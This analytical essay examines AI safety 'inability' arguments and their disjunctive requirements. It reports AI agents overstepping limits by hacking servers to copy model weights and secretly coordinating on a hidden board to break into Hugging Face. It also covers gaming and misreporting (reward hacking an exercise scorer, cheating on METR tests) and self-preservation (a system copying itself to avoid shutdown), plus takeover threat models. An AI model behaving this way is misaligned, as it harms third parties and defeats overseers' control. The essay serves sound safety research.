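What copying requires is that the system can get at a set of weights, and there are at least two ways for that to be true. Let E mean that the system can extract protected weights, and A that the weights are already available to it, for example because the developer has published them. Then the weights requirement becomes:

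W ↔ (E ∨ A)

To rule out W, a developer has to rule out both E, which is a capability, and A, which is a circumstance that no test of the model's abilities can rule out. A published model would still meet the requirement even if it failed every extraction task an evaluator devised. W is true of every published model, so it cannot separate the dangerous ones from the rest, much as access to guidance could not separate the successful novices from the others in the laboratory trial.

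For a model whose weights are private, a developer can try to show that A is false with evidence about who holds the weights and how well they are protected. That evidence can go out of date without any change in the model, because someone may steal the weights or the company may release them. Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold even if the developer published the system, which would make A true, so this evidence cannot support one. By the same standard, a model's failure to extract its own weights can support only a control argument, which depends on the security continuing to work.

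Teaching a new model from the original's output might be another substitute for copying the weights. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested this and other ways for a model to reproduce. Small models can reproduce in principle, but Hintze considers the teaching route technically and economically infeasible for large ones for now. The economic obstacle is another circumstance, since it depends on the price of training.

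Circumstances can stand in for other capabilities too. A person could pass the identity check for a system that cannot, pay for its compute, or supply the motive. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, though the 2025 Fudan paper describes a system that copied itself without explicit instructions after learning that people planned to shut it down. Spontaneous motive hardly matters for systems that people instruct to replicate, and neither model in the 2024 trials ever refused.

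### Copying across hacked servers

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade, had agents do more of the work themselves. An agent had to break into a server through a flaw the researchers had planted, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy running. Excluding runs in which a model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%). Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, matched GPT-5.4's rate with 16 of 48. Claude Opus 4, a model from a year earlier, succeeded in only 2 of 36, so the same test run then would have suggested much less risk.

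The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a larger Qwen model instead. Most successful agents copied its weights from the machine they started on. A minority, most often Opus 4.6, noticed that the weights were publicly available and downloaded them, although nobody had suggested this. Once one capable model is public, a private model can set up running agents without extracting any weights. Lack of access to Opus's weights is still an obstacle if the harm in question is a population of copies of Opus, but not if it is a spreading population of capable agents.

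Using the substitute leaves the original system with weaker offspring. When copies of the larger Qwen model attacked further servers, they succeeded in 9% of non-refusing runs at the next step and 6% at the one after. A population grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before it is shut down. At a 9% success rate, that takes about 11 attempts, or roughly six to eleven hours if each attempt lasts the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues give for a replication. Against targets this weak, a copy might need to survive for only hours, rather than months, to meet the persistence requirement.

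Real servers would usually be harder targets than the test servers, each of which had a single simple flaw and none of the usual defences. The researchers also supplied each server's address and suitable hardware. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and argued that sending around 100 gigabytes through a company's network would attract attention. Air and colleagues reply in effect that transfers of this size are routine where people already run AI models, and that these places also have the hardware a copy would need. Neither side has measured how often real defenders would notice such transfers.

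Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding servers that have suitable processors and that current open models can reach and break into, though they did not test this step. The availability of such servers is also a circumstance, but requiring it helps defenders, because "and" joins it to the other requirements. If replication by this route needs vulnerable servers of the right kind, fixing those servers blocks the route whatever the model can do. Publicly available weights have the opposite effect, because "or" joins them to a capability and makes that capability unnecessary. Few internet-facing servers have suitable processors today, but this protection may weaken. Air and colleagues expect the number of possible targets to grow as capable models get smaller and more organisations install the hardware.

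## Many agents in place of one long-running agent

METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to replicate by itself. This judgement depended on the claim that such harm requires a single system able to carry out very long tasks unaided, rather than on a list of routes. But in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into another company's systems, which raises the possibility that a group could do what none of its members could do alone.

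### The time-horizon requirement

A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model tasks of many lengths and fitting a logistic curve to its success rates. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not measure how long a model can keep running. An agent can run for days without finishing a task that takes a person an hour.

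The requirement is clearest in METR's 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR assessed whether models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months could speed up AI research more than tenfold or replicate outside human control. It extrapolated the growth in time horizons on deliberately pessimistic assumptions and projected a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Most other extrapolations also gave less than 20 hours, a level METR described as "still below what we consider necessary" for either danger. The requirement is therefore somewhere above 20 hours. METR's earlier verdict on GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, covered successors that improved on it by no more than GPT-5 had improved on OpenAI's o3.

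METR's reasons are mostly about reliability. Checking an AI system's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so a tenfold speed-up leaves almost no time for human review. A system trying to replicate would have to keep working while fraud teams and police tried to catch it. Agents also do worse in messy real settings than on software benchmarks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons probably vary greatly between fields.

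These are good reasons to expect one short-horizon agent to fail, but weaker reasons to expect a group to fail, because some agents could review the code that others write or take over from those that fail. METR's judgement on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also conditional on "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". Affordances are the things a model's surroundings let it do, and a way to contact hundreds of other agents is arguably one.

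### The Hugging Face incident

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each exercise required an agent to exploit one particular flaw, but an estimated 30–40% were unintentionally impossible.

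OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the attack compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

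The agents were mainly trying to pass exercises they could not solve. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They spent days on this problem, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer.

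It was nevertheless elaborately organised. The agent that started the board concluded that its own exercise was impossible, and about ten hours later gave its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger budget. The newcomer coordinated hundreds of other agents and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents developed rules for pausing and vetoing each other's work, and eventually signed important messages cryptographically. The rules did not always help. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none objected.

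### Whether the break-in was a deviant success

METR's requirement was about accelerating AI research and rogue replication. The agents did neither, so the break-in does not contradict it. The incident can be a deviant success only against a broader claim, such as the claim that breaking into a well-run company's systems over several days requires an agent with a long horizon. Even then, someone would have to show that no individual agent had a long horizon and that coordination made up for the lack.

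The evidence on the first point is thin. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model, and OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model and restricted even its own researchers' access, so nobody is likely to measure the model's horizon soon. OpenAI reports that the agents went from a first foothold to administrator-level access in under 13 hours. But this is elapsed time with many agents working in parallel, so it doesn't show how long a skilled person would have needed.

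It is also unclear how much of the break-in a single agent carried out. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the compromise to "an instance" of the research model. If that means one agent, that agent may have had the required capability itself, and the other 700 may have mattered less than a reader would expect from their number. But in the timeline in Wijk and colleagues' report, one agent made the first two discoveries the attack depended on, and a different agent made the next about 11 hours later, after hundreds of agents had joined. Both accounts could be right if one agent did most of the later work using what others had shared.

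There is better evidence that coordination added something, though it comes mostly from the attempts to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones in those attempts that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, no agent could watch the scorer at work, because the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and its run had ended. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs had ended, although they risked failing their own exercise and gained nothing by it. Other agents can learn from an experiment that ends an agent's run, but that agent cannot, however long its horizon is.

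Wijk and colleagues qualify this heavily. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and the researchers found it hard to tell how far coordination had helped the agents rather than distracted them. The researchers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts, and worry that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

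At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. The agents that stopped included all eleven that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the attack's most important coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The group may have depended on its coordinators, but activity could also have fallen because the group had lost many ordinary members or because the attack was not producing clues about the scorer. It would be useful to compare the agents that used the board with the thousands that never found it, but the analysis covers only those that used it. On this evidence, the break-in could be a deviant success of the broader claim, but nobody has shown that it was.

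### Three readings of one model's horizon

GPT-5.6 Sol, the minor participant, does have a measured horizon, or rather three. METR (2026) evaluated it in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. The estimate depends on what evaluators do with those attempts:

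| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

On the first reading, Sol falls short of a requirement of more than 20 hours, although the interval extends well past 20 hours. If a group of such agents completed a longer task, their success would be deviant. On the third reading, Sol probably had the required capability all along, and the right response to the group's success would be that the usual measurement had missed it. The second reading leaves open whether Sol meets the requirement, even if 71 hours is exactly right, because METR did not say how far above 20 hours the requirement lies.

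The scoring rule used to matter much less. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR got 2 hours 42 minutes when it counted cheating as failure and about 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted it as success, a ratio of 1.4. For Sol, seven months later, the ratio was more than 20.

Whether cheating on a test should count as a failure depends on the harm being assessed. A faked result should count as a failure in a test of whether a model can do AI research that people can rely on. But if the test is meant to show whether the model can break into systems, exploiting a bug in the test environment is closer to the harm than an honest solution would be. The attempts that METR normally scores as failures may therefore be some of the most relevant evidence about an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

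METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This conclusion is consistent with the lowest figure, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But the trend and the benchmark scores are indirect evidence that a capability is absent, and they concern what one agent can do.

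### One long horizon or many coordinated agents

The obvious repair is a disjunction. Let L mean that one agent has a long horizon, K that many agents coordinate effectively, and U that the system can make sustained progress on a long task. Then:

H → U, and U ↔ (L ∨ K)

There is a good case for adding K even if the break-in was not a deviant success. METR measured individual agents, so its results were never evidence that a group would fail. This gap existed before the incident drew attention to it.

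The word "effectively" rules out nothing if it covers whatever succeeds, and "weakness" had the same problem in the hacking exercise. Evaluators could instead define K as the ability to exchange messages, which is easy to recognise but much too common. All 1,200 agents on the board met that definition, including the 500 or so that did not join the attack.

METR's measure gives a better definition if evaluators apply it to the whole system. They could say that a system, however many agents it contains, makes sustained progress if it completes at least half of tasks that take a skilled person more than a stated number of hours. The list is then unnecessary, because a single agent is a group of one. The definition also covers arrangements that L and K describe poorly, such as a series of agents that each continue from the last one's notes, or a person who divides a long job into short pieces.

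One drawback is that a group's horizon depends on its size, budget and means of communication as well as on the model, so no single figure applies to all groups running the same model. An inability argument would have to specify the largest and best-equipped group it covers.

### What a test of a group would measure

A test of one agent can support the claim that L is false, but it doesn't settle whether K is true, because a group can do better than its members, or its members can interfere with one another.

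Repetition alone can make a large difference. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 30 minutes. A logistic curve through those two points, with task length on a logarithmic scale, implies a success rate of about 6.7% on tasks that take a person 66 hours. Ten independent attempts would then be enough for an even chance of at least one success:

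1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5

Ten agents that never communicated could therefore have a horizon more than 20 times as long as one agent's if they failed independently and something could identify the successful attempt. Copies of one model probably fail in many of the same places, so the real gain would be smaller.

A calculation that METR made for another purpose gives a rough idea of how much smaller. To check how long a horizon its tasks could measure, METR imagined a composite agent that matched the best-performing agent on each task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that seemed faulty. METR warned that choosing the best agent after seeing the results biases the figure upwards, and that no real agent could come close with one attempt per task. But a group of agents can make many attempts and, on tasks where success is easy to check, choose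 the best afterwards.

An evaluation that isolated coordination would compare three arrangements with the same total budget:

1. one agent that has the whole budget;
2. many agents that cannot communicate, scored by their best result;
3. many agents that can communicate.

Comparing the first two shows what repetition and variety add, and comparing the last two shows what communication adds. To test METR's requirement, evaluators would need tasks that take a person more than 20 hours, and METR had very few of those in 2025. Evaluators would also have to vary the number of agents, since ten may fail where a thousand succeed.

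Even a good result would depend on circumstances, much as the weights requirement for self-replication depends on whether the weights are public. The agents in July could coordinate because OpenAI ran them in parallel, gave some of them budgets for several days and left a channel open by mistake. A developer can close such channels, but an argument that relies on this depends on the developer's control working, not on the agents being unable to coordinate. On 27 June, an alert had led OpenAI's staff to agents using an improvised message board, and OpenAI reports that the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

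METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. This analysis covers groups of agents as well as single agents, but its result depends as much on the developer's monitoring as on what the agents can do.

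## Whether catastrophe requires superintelligence

In the cases so far, listing more alternatives repaired a claim that an AI system could not do some harm. People who argue that the danger is real also use such lists, to show that a catastrophe does not depend on one particular chain of events or on a superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses people at practically every intellectual task).

### Six superpowers

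Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked how an AI that began as mere software could take over the world. To do so it would need a "decisive strategic advantage", which is a lead over everyone else large enough for complete world domination. He listed six abilities that could help it get one, and said that a system has a "superpower" if it is good enough at any of them:

- intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence)
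- strategizing
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, an ability meets the standard only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

A superintelligence would have all six superpowers. Bostrom thought it unclear whether a system could have only some of them for long, because one can lead to the others. A system that is good at intelligence amplification can improve itself until it gains the skills it lacks. A system that is brilliant at strategy could arrange to become the one that human programmers work hardest to improve. An AI confined to an isolated computer might talk its guards into releasing it, or hack its way out. If it could do neither, it might first use intelligence amplification to gain one of those skills.

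He therefore distinguishes a system's direct reach, what it can do now, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after developing new abilities. A capability test measures direct reach. If he is right, when a system that is very good at improving itself fails a test of social manipulation, the failure is weak evidence that it couldn't learn to manipulate people later.

One weakness in this reasoning is that one superpower may presuppose the others instead of leading to them. Bostrom himself suggests that an engineering AI might need broad intellectual abilities to interpret requests, obtain materials and deal with unexpected faults. The requirement of "any one of the six" would then amount to several of them together, which is harder to meet.

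On this account, a system's starting abilities matter little if nobody competes with it while it acquires the rest, and that condition is the other weak point. In a comment on *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), from the same reading group, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to think AI exceptional without them. He argued that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, which could confiscate what it had built.

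### Relaxing the requirements

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Sotala tried to show how much of this story is unnecessary for a catastrophe. In his summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018), he explains that he did this because focusing on one scenario makes it easy to miss others and invites the fair criticism that the scenario has too many specific details to be likely.

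He accepts that superintelligence is an extreme case worth preparing for. But people worry about it because it would, by assumption, have the abilities needed for a takeover. An AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying. He calls them "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. Human-level intelligence is enough in some positions; for example, whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

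Sotala relaxed the other requirements of the standard story as well:

| Standard story | Alternatives that Sotala adds |
|---|---|
| The AI becomes superintelligent by improving itself | It has one or more crucial capabilities, or people gradually hand power to AIs |
| It gains a decisive strategic advantage | It gains a "major" one, enough to risk ten million or more deaths |
| It escapes from its developers | They release it, or it stays confined but people always follow its advice |
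| It waits until it can win | It acts early, although it will probably fail |
| There is one AI | There are several |

The lower standard for success covers outcomes that the original definition leaves out, such as an attack that destroys both humanity and the AI. This would be a catastrophe, but it would not give the AI world domination. An AI that its developers release also does not need to defeat any security. Sotala suggests that developers might free an AI for profit, for criminal or ethical reasons, in desperation, or because they believe that it is safe. If they believe it is safe because they think it lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe, a mistaken inability argument could contribute to one.

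The case for attacking early depends on competition between AIs. Suppose two AIs could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so an AI with a slim chance of success now may attack rather than wait for a slimmer one. In one example scenario, several weak AIs reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

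Each scenario combines one entry from every heading in his summary table, so the structure is an "and" of several "ors". The table has nine sources of capability, nine ways to become autonomous, two levels of advantage and a choice between one AI and many. That makes 324 combinations, not all of them plausible, and the count leaves out how capable an AI must be before it turns against people.

One of the nine sources is "something else", so the list covers every possible capability, just as "conventional or novel" covers every possible attack in the cyber safety case. This is less of a problem here than in an inability argument, because someone who claims that an AI could cause a catastrophe needs only one route that works.

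### Required steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, presents the case for concern as a chain of premises that must all hold. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls an APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) system, which must have three properties: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; it makes and carries out plans; and it understands what gaining power over people would let it do.

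He gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. For the last two premises combined, the table shows the probability implied by his overall estimate of about 5%.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
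| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and that is an existential catastrophe | about 37% | about 5% |

An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Carlsmith's argument as its example of a conjunctive model, in which disaster requires several conditions at once, whereas in a disjunctive model any one of several is enough. But a conjunctive argument doesn't have to require superintelligence. Carlsmith notes that an APS system, unlike Bostrom's superintelligence, need not outperform humans in every strategically relevant field. His later premises also contain alternatives. An AI could gain power by hacking, earning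 or stealing money, hiring people, or persuading them, and the damage could come from one system or from many. The two models differ mainly in which parts of the same structure they make explicit.

### Adding routes and adding steps

That choice can still change an estimate a great deal. Suppose each route to a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, each required step has an 80% chance of holding, and all of them are independent:

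| Number of items | At least one route happens | Every step holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 64% |
| 3 | 27% | 51% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% |
| 10 | 65% | 11% |

Neither column is reliable if the items are correlated, and routes to an AI catastrophe almost certainly are. Suppose every route depends on the AI turning against people, which has a 20% chance, and that each route then has an even chance of working. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but five together have a 19% chance, not the 41% they would have if they were independent, and no number of routes can take the total above 20%. Adding routes makes little difference once the shared requirement is the main obstacle. Routes also overlap in time. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, pointed out that his four routes to a decisive advantage were not mutually exclusive, because an AI that had gained power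 gradually could later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

Correlation has the opposite effect on required steps. If one underlying fact settles all five steps, and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 80%, rather than the 33% it would be if they were independent. Carlsmith avoids simply assuming independence by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises. But he warns that people find it hard to imagine having really learned that the earlier premises are true, so they may still treat the steps as more independent than they are.

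He also warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, which would make the answer depend on the number of premises. Someone who never goes above 95% would give a 14-step argument less than a 50% chance, even if every step were certain. Disjunctions are distorted in a similar way if that person also never goes below 5%, because they would then see a 51% chance that at least one of 14 routes works, even if none could.

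Omitting a route makes a disjunctive estimate too low, while omitting a step makes a conjunctive estimate too high. Carlsmith considers his figure a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because one could happen even if some of his six premises were false. For example, a non-APS system might seek power, or somebody might build an APS system out of curiosity despite weak incentives. But a route that looks like a single item usually contains several steps, and an estimate that leaves them out will be too high. "Biological warfare", for instance, includes the laboratory work that most of the novices in the 2025 trial failed at.

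### The charge of unfalsifiability

Each added route gives a critic more to rule out. A critic who proves that an AI could not hack its way out of a laboratory still has to consider persuasion, deliberate release and "something else". Bostrom's takeover scenario is harder still to refute. He stipulates that the AI does not adopt a plan so stupid that people today can foresee its failure, and adds that a superintelligence could probably think of a better plan than any human can. Showing that a particular plan would fail therefore shows only that the AI would not choose it.

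It is sometimes reasonable to predict success without saying how it will happen. Anyone can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without knowing which moves the champion will make. But that prediction is based on a long record of champions beating beginners, and no such record exists for superintelligences.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They write on behalf of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have alien preferences and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett et al. object to how the two respond to evidence, not to how many routes they list. They say the pair did not foresee today's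 language models or how easy it would be to make such models behave in a friendly way, and then argued that their theory had been compatible with this all along. Barnett et al. conclude that the theory "only ever explains data after the fact".

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence, such as a model resorting to blackmail, another cheating on coding tasks and a third becoming extremely flattering. They say these cases look just like what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human and so fits a theory of human-like drives better. They also say that the theory "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch one doing so. Both answers depend on evidence being able to count against the theory, which is hard to reconcile with calling it unfalsifiable. A more defensible charge is that its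 supporters haven't said in advance which observations would make them give it up.

One reader of a reposted copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. An argument can be good without new data if people already accept its premises, but the disputed premise here is about what training does to an AI's motives, which is an empirical question.

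In a more substantial reply, which Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods then have to work the first time on one that could. They consider good behaviour before that point poor evidence about what happens after it. The essay disputes that such a sharp point exists. It argues that Microsoft is neither easy to shut down nor able to conquer the world, and that AIs will pass through a similar middle range in which people can find and fix problems. This disagreement is at least partly testable, because it depends on whether methods that work on weaker systems keep working as systems get stronger.

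Testability also depends on which theories are being compared. If optimists and pessimists expect the same events until an AI is able to take over, no earlier event can favour either view. The optimists' view is then no more testable than the pessimists'. This is a fair answer to the objection that only one side's view is untestable, but it gives neither side a reason to be confident.

### Popper and Lakatos on revising a claim

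The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory has to forbid something. Scientists may revise a theory after a failed prediction, but he objected to ad hoc changes, which rescue the theory by making it harder to test. Adding a disjunct to a necessity claim is open to this objection because the new claim forbids less.

Popper also pointed out that searching cannot refute a claim that at least one of something exists, because the next place searched might contain it. "Some route to an AI catastrophe exists" is such a claim. The opposite claim, "No system of this type can cause a catastrophe", would be refuted by one catastrophe from such a system, but years without one would not prove it. Some of the unfalsifiability that critics complain about therefore comes from the form of the claim rather than from evasion by the people making it. Critics can still ask them for specific routes,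 which others can test.

The effect of adding a route to the list also depends on what is claimed about it. "Each of these five routes could work" is a bolder claim than "each of these four could work", because the fifth might not work. But a writer who claims "at least one of these will happen" can make that claim easier to defend by adding a route, without showing that any particular route is dangerous.

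Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, thought that scientists are often right to protect a theory from an observation that conflicts with it. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to that position. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but never found it. Both proposals were made to save Newton's theory after a failed prediction. For Lakatos, a revision is progressive if it predicts something new and some of what it predicts is later confirmed. A theory is degenerating if scientists only ever revise it to fit what has already happened.

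### One test for risk claims and safety claims

If crucial capabilities can be enough for a catastrophe, as Sotala's main revision holds, AI could reach a dangerous level of ability in one field before it surpasses people in the rest. Events since 2018 partly fit this prediction. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capabilities based on cyber tests alone. The evidence is much weaker in biology, where the trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025. Neither result shows that a crucial capability is enough for a catastrophe. Someone who thinks superintelligence is necessary can accept both results and still deny that a model with such a capability could kill ten million people.

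That disagreement is testable only if proponents of the risk claim state how much capability is enough. Sotala says that this depends on the world's defences at the time, which is probably true. But if a model reaches a supposedly dangerous level and nothing happens, proponents can always say that the defences were better than expected. To make a meaningful prediction, they have to specify both the capability and the defences beforehand.

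Both sides of the dispute over AI motives can fit the same incident to their views. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how an exercise was scored. People who expect AIs to have alien drives can say they meant this kind of behaviour. Barnett and colleagues can say it fits their view too, because they had named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks. But if Barnett and colleagues treated every such incident as a fault that developers will fix in the next version, their optimism would be as hard to disprove as the pessimism they criticise.

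Safety claims that gain disjuncts have to pass the same test. The cyber claim expanded to include finding misconfigurations passes in part, because what the UK AI Security Institute found on its own research platform confirms that the added route is real. But the expanded claim also predicts that systems that can neither exploit software flaws nor find misconfigurations will fail, and only new cases can test that prediction.

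The corresponding claim about biological weapons is less informative. As long as its conditions can be met by any written guidance "good enough to replace" skill, it can't be used to predict whether an untrained group with a chatbot would succeed.

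## When a disjunctive requirement can support a safety argument

An inability argument that uses a disjunction works only if the developer can show that every item in the disjunction is absent. Some items are much harder to rule out than others because they are not capabilities of the AI system.

### The five AI cases compared

| Case | The harm was said to require | Deviant success | Added item | Kind of item | Can a test show its absence? |
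|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise | Exploiting software flaws | A model got the flag through a service left open by mistake | Finding misconfigurations | Test fault | Yes, with an exercise that contains a misconfiguration on purpose |
| Biological weapons | The maker's own laboratory skill | None for a weapon; five novices without an AI model completed safe, easier tasks | Good written guidance, or a skilled helper | Human help | Guidance: partly, in trials on safe tasks. A helper: no |
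| Self-replication | Extracting protected weights | Models copied weights that researchers had supplied | Weights already available | Circumstance | Not by testing the model |
| Many agents | One agent with a long time horizon | Possibly the Hugging Face break-in | Many agents that coordinate | Group of agents | Only for groups of a stated size, budget and means of communication |
| Catastrophe | Superintelligence | None | One crucial capability | Weaker threshold | Only if someone states how much capability is enough, and against which defences |

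The hacking exercise is the only case where a model clearly succeeded by a route outside the original claim, and the model harmed nobody. The replication trials contradict a claim about copying weights, but no system spread across the internet. For biological weapons and superintelligence, people have argued that a substitute could work, but they could not point to an instance of the harm.

The item revealed by a faulty test is the easiest to handle because it is still a skill of the model. A skilled helper and published weights are outside the model, so an argument that depends on their absence is no longer an argument from inability alone.

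The disjunction in the superintelligence row sets a lower threshold rather than making the list longer. A superintelligence would have every crucial capability, so "superintelligence or a crucial capability" is true of exactly the same systems as "a crucial capability", and the original requirement of superintelligence is redundant.

A disjunctive requirement needs more than testable items to support a safety argument. The items need a common feature that excludes some cases, and the list needs support from evidence obtained after its last revision. The tests must reliably rule out every item, and the developer needs grounds for thinking that no route is missing from the list.

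### A common factor that excludes something

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, uses jade to show why evidence about one item on a list may not be evidence about another. Jade turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite, so "Jade is green" combines two laws, one for each mineral. Suppose millions of jade samples have been found to be green, but all of them were jadeite. Each sample fits the law, but none of them are evidence about the colour of nephrite.

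Kim also gives the general form of the problem:

1. People have observed many Fs, and all of them were G.
2. Each of these is also an example of something that is "F or H" and is G, whatever H may be.
3. If such examples confirm "everything that is F or H is G", they also confirm "every H is G", which follows from it.
4. Observing Fs would then confirm a claim about Hs that nobody has looked at.

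Since this is absurd, examples that fit a generalisation about "F or H" do not always confirm it.

Safety evaluators could easily make this mistake. If a company's tests caught all 39 systems known to exploit software flaws, the company might report that its tests caught 39 out of 39 systems that "exploit flaws or find misconfigurations", even though it would have no evidence that the tests can catch a system that finds misconfigurations.

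The necessity claim, that every success involves X or Y, is less exposed to this problem because its disjunction comes at the end. A success that involves X supports the claim. But if 39 of 40 successes used exploits and one used a misconfiguration, they mainly give evaluators reason to expect more exploits. They give little reason to expect that the next success without an exploit will use a misconfiguration rather than something new. To justify that expectation, evaluators need to know what the two routes share and why other routes would lack it.

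Someone could object that any category can be split this way. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet green African emeralds are still evidence that other emeralds are green. Kim replies that there is nothing wrong with "or" itself. African and non-African emeralds are alike in the ways that matter to their colour, whereas jadeite and nephrite may not be.

Molina Marchese (2024, *Organon F*) makes a better case for mixed lists. Biologists and psychologists often work with clusters of properties that vary from case to case but reliably occur together, as in a biological species. Molina Marchese argues that such a cluster can be stable enough to support explanations even though its members share no single essence. By this standard, exploiting flaws and finding misconfigurations could belong together if some general ability makes models good at both.

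That is a reasonable standard, but to meet it evaluators would have to measure both skills in many models and show that the scores rise together. Even then, a developer could break the correlation by training a model on only one of the skills.

Kim drew a larger conclusion from jade, arguing that if different kinds of brain produce pain in different ways, there may be no scientific laws about pain in general. McClamrock's reply, *Emergence Unscathed*, rejects this. The narrower point about evidence doesn't depend on who is right about psychology.

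A factor is useful only if its definition establishes in advance what would not count. For example, evaluators might define a weakness as a fault that an independent auditor could have found from the code and settings without being told anything about the attack. An administrative service left open by mistake would count as a weakness under this definition, but an employee giving away a password would not. A break-in that relied on such an employee would therefore refute the claim that every break-in uses a weakness.

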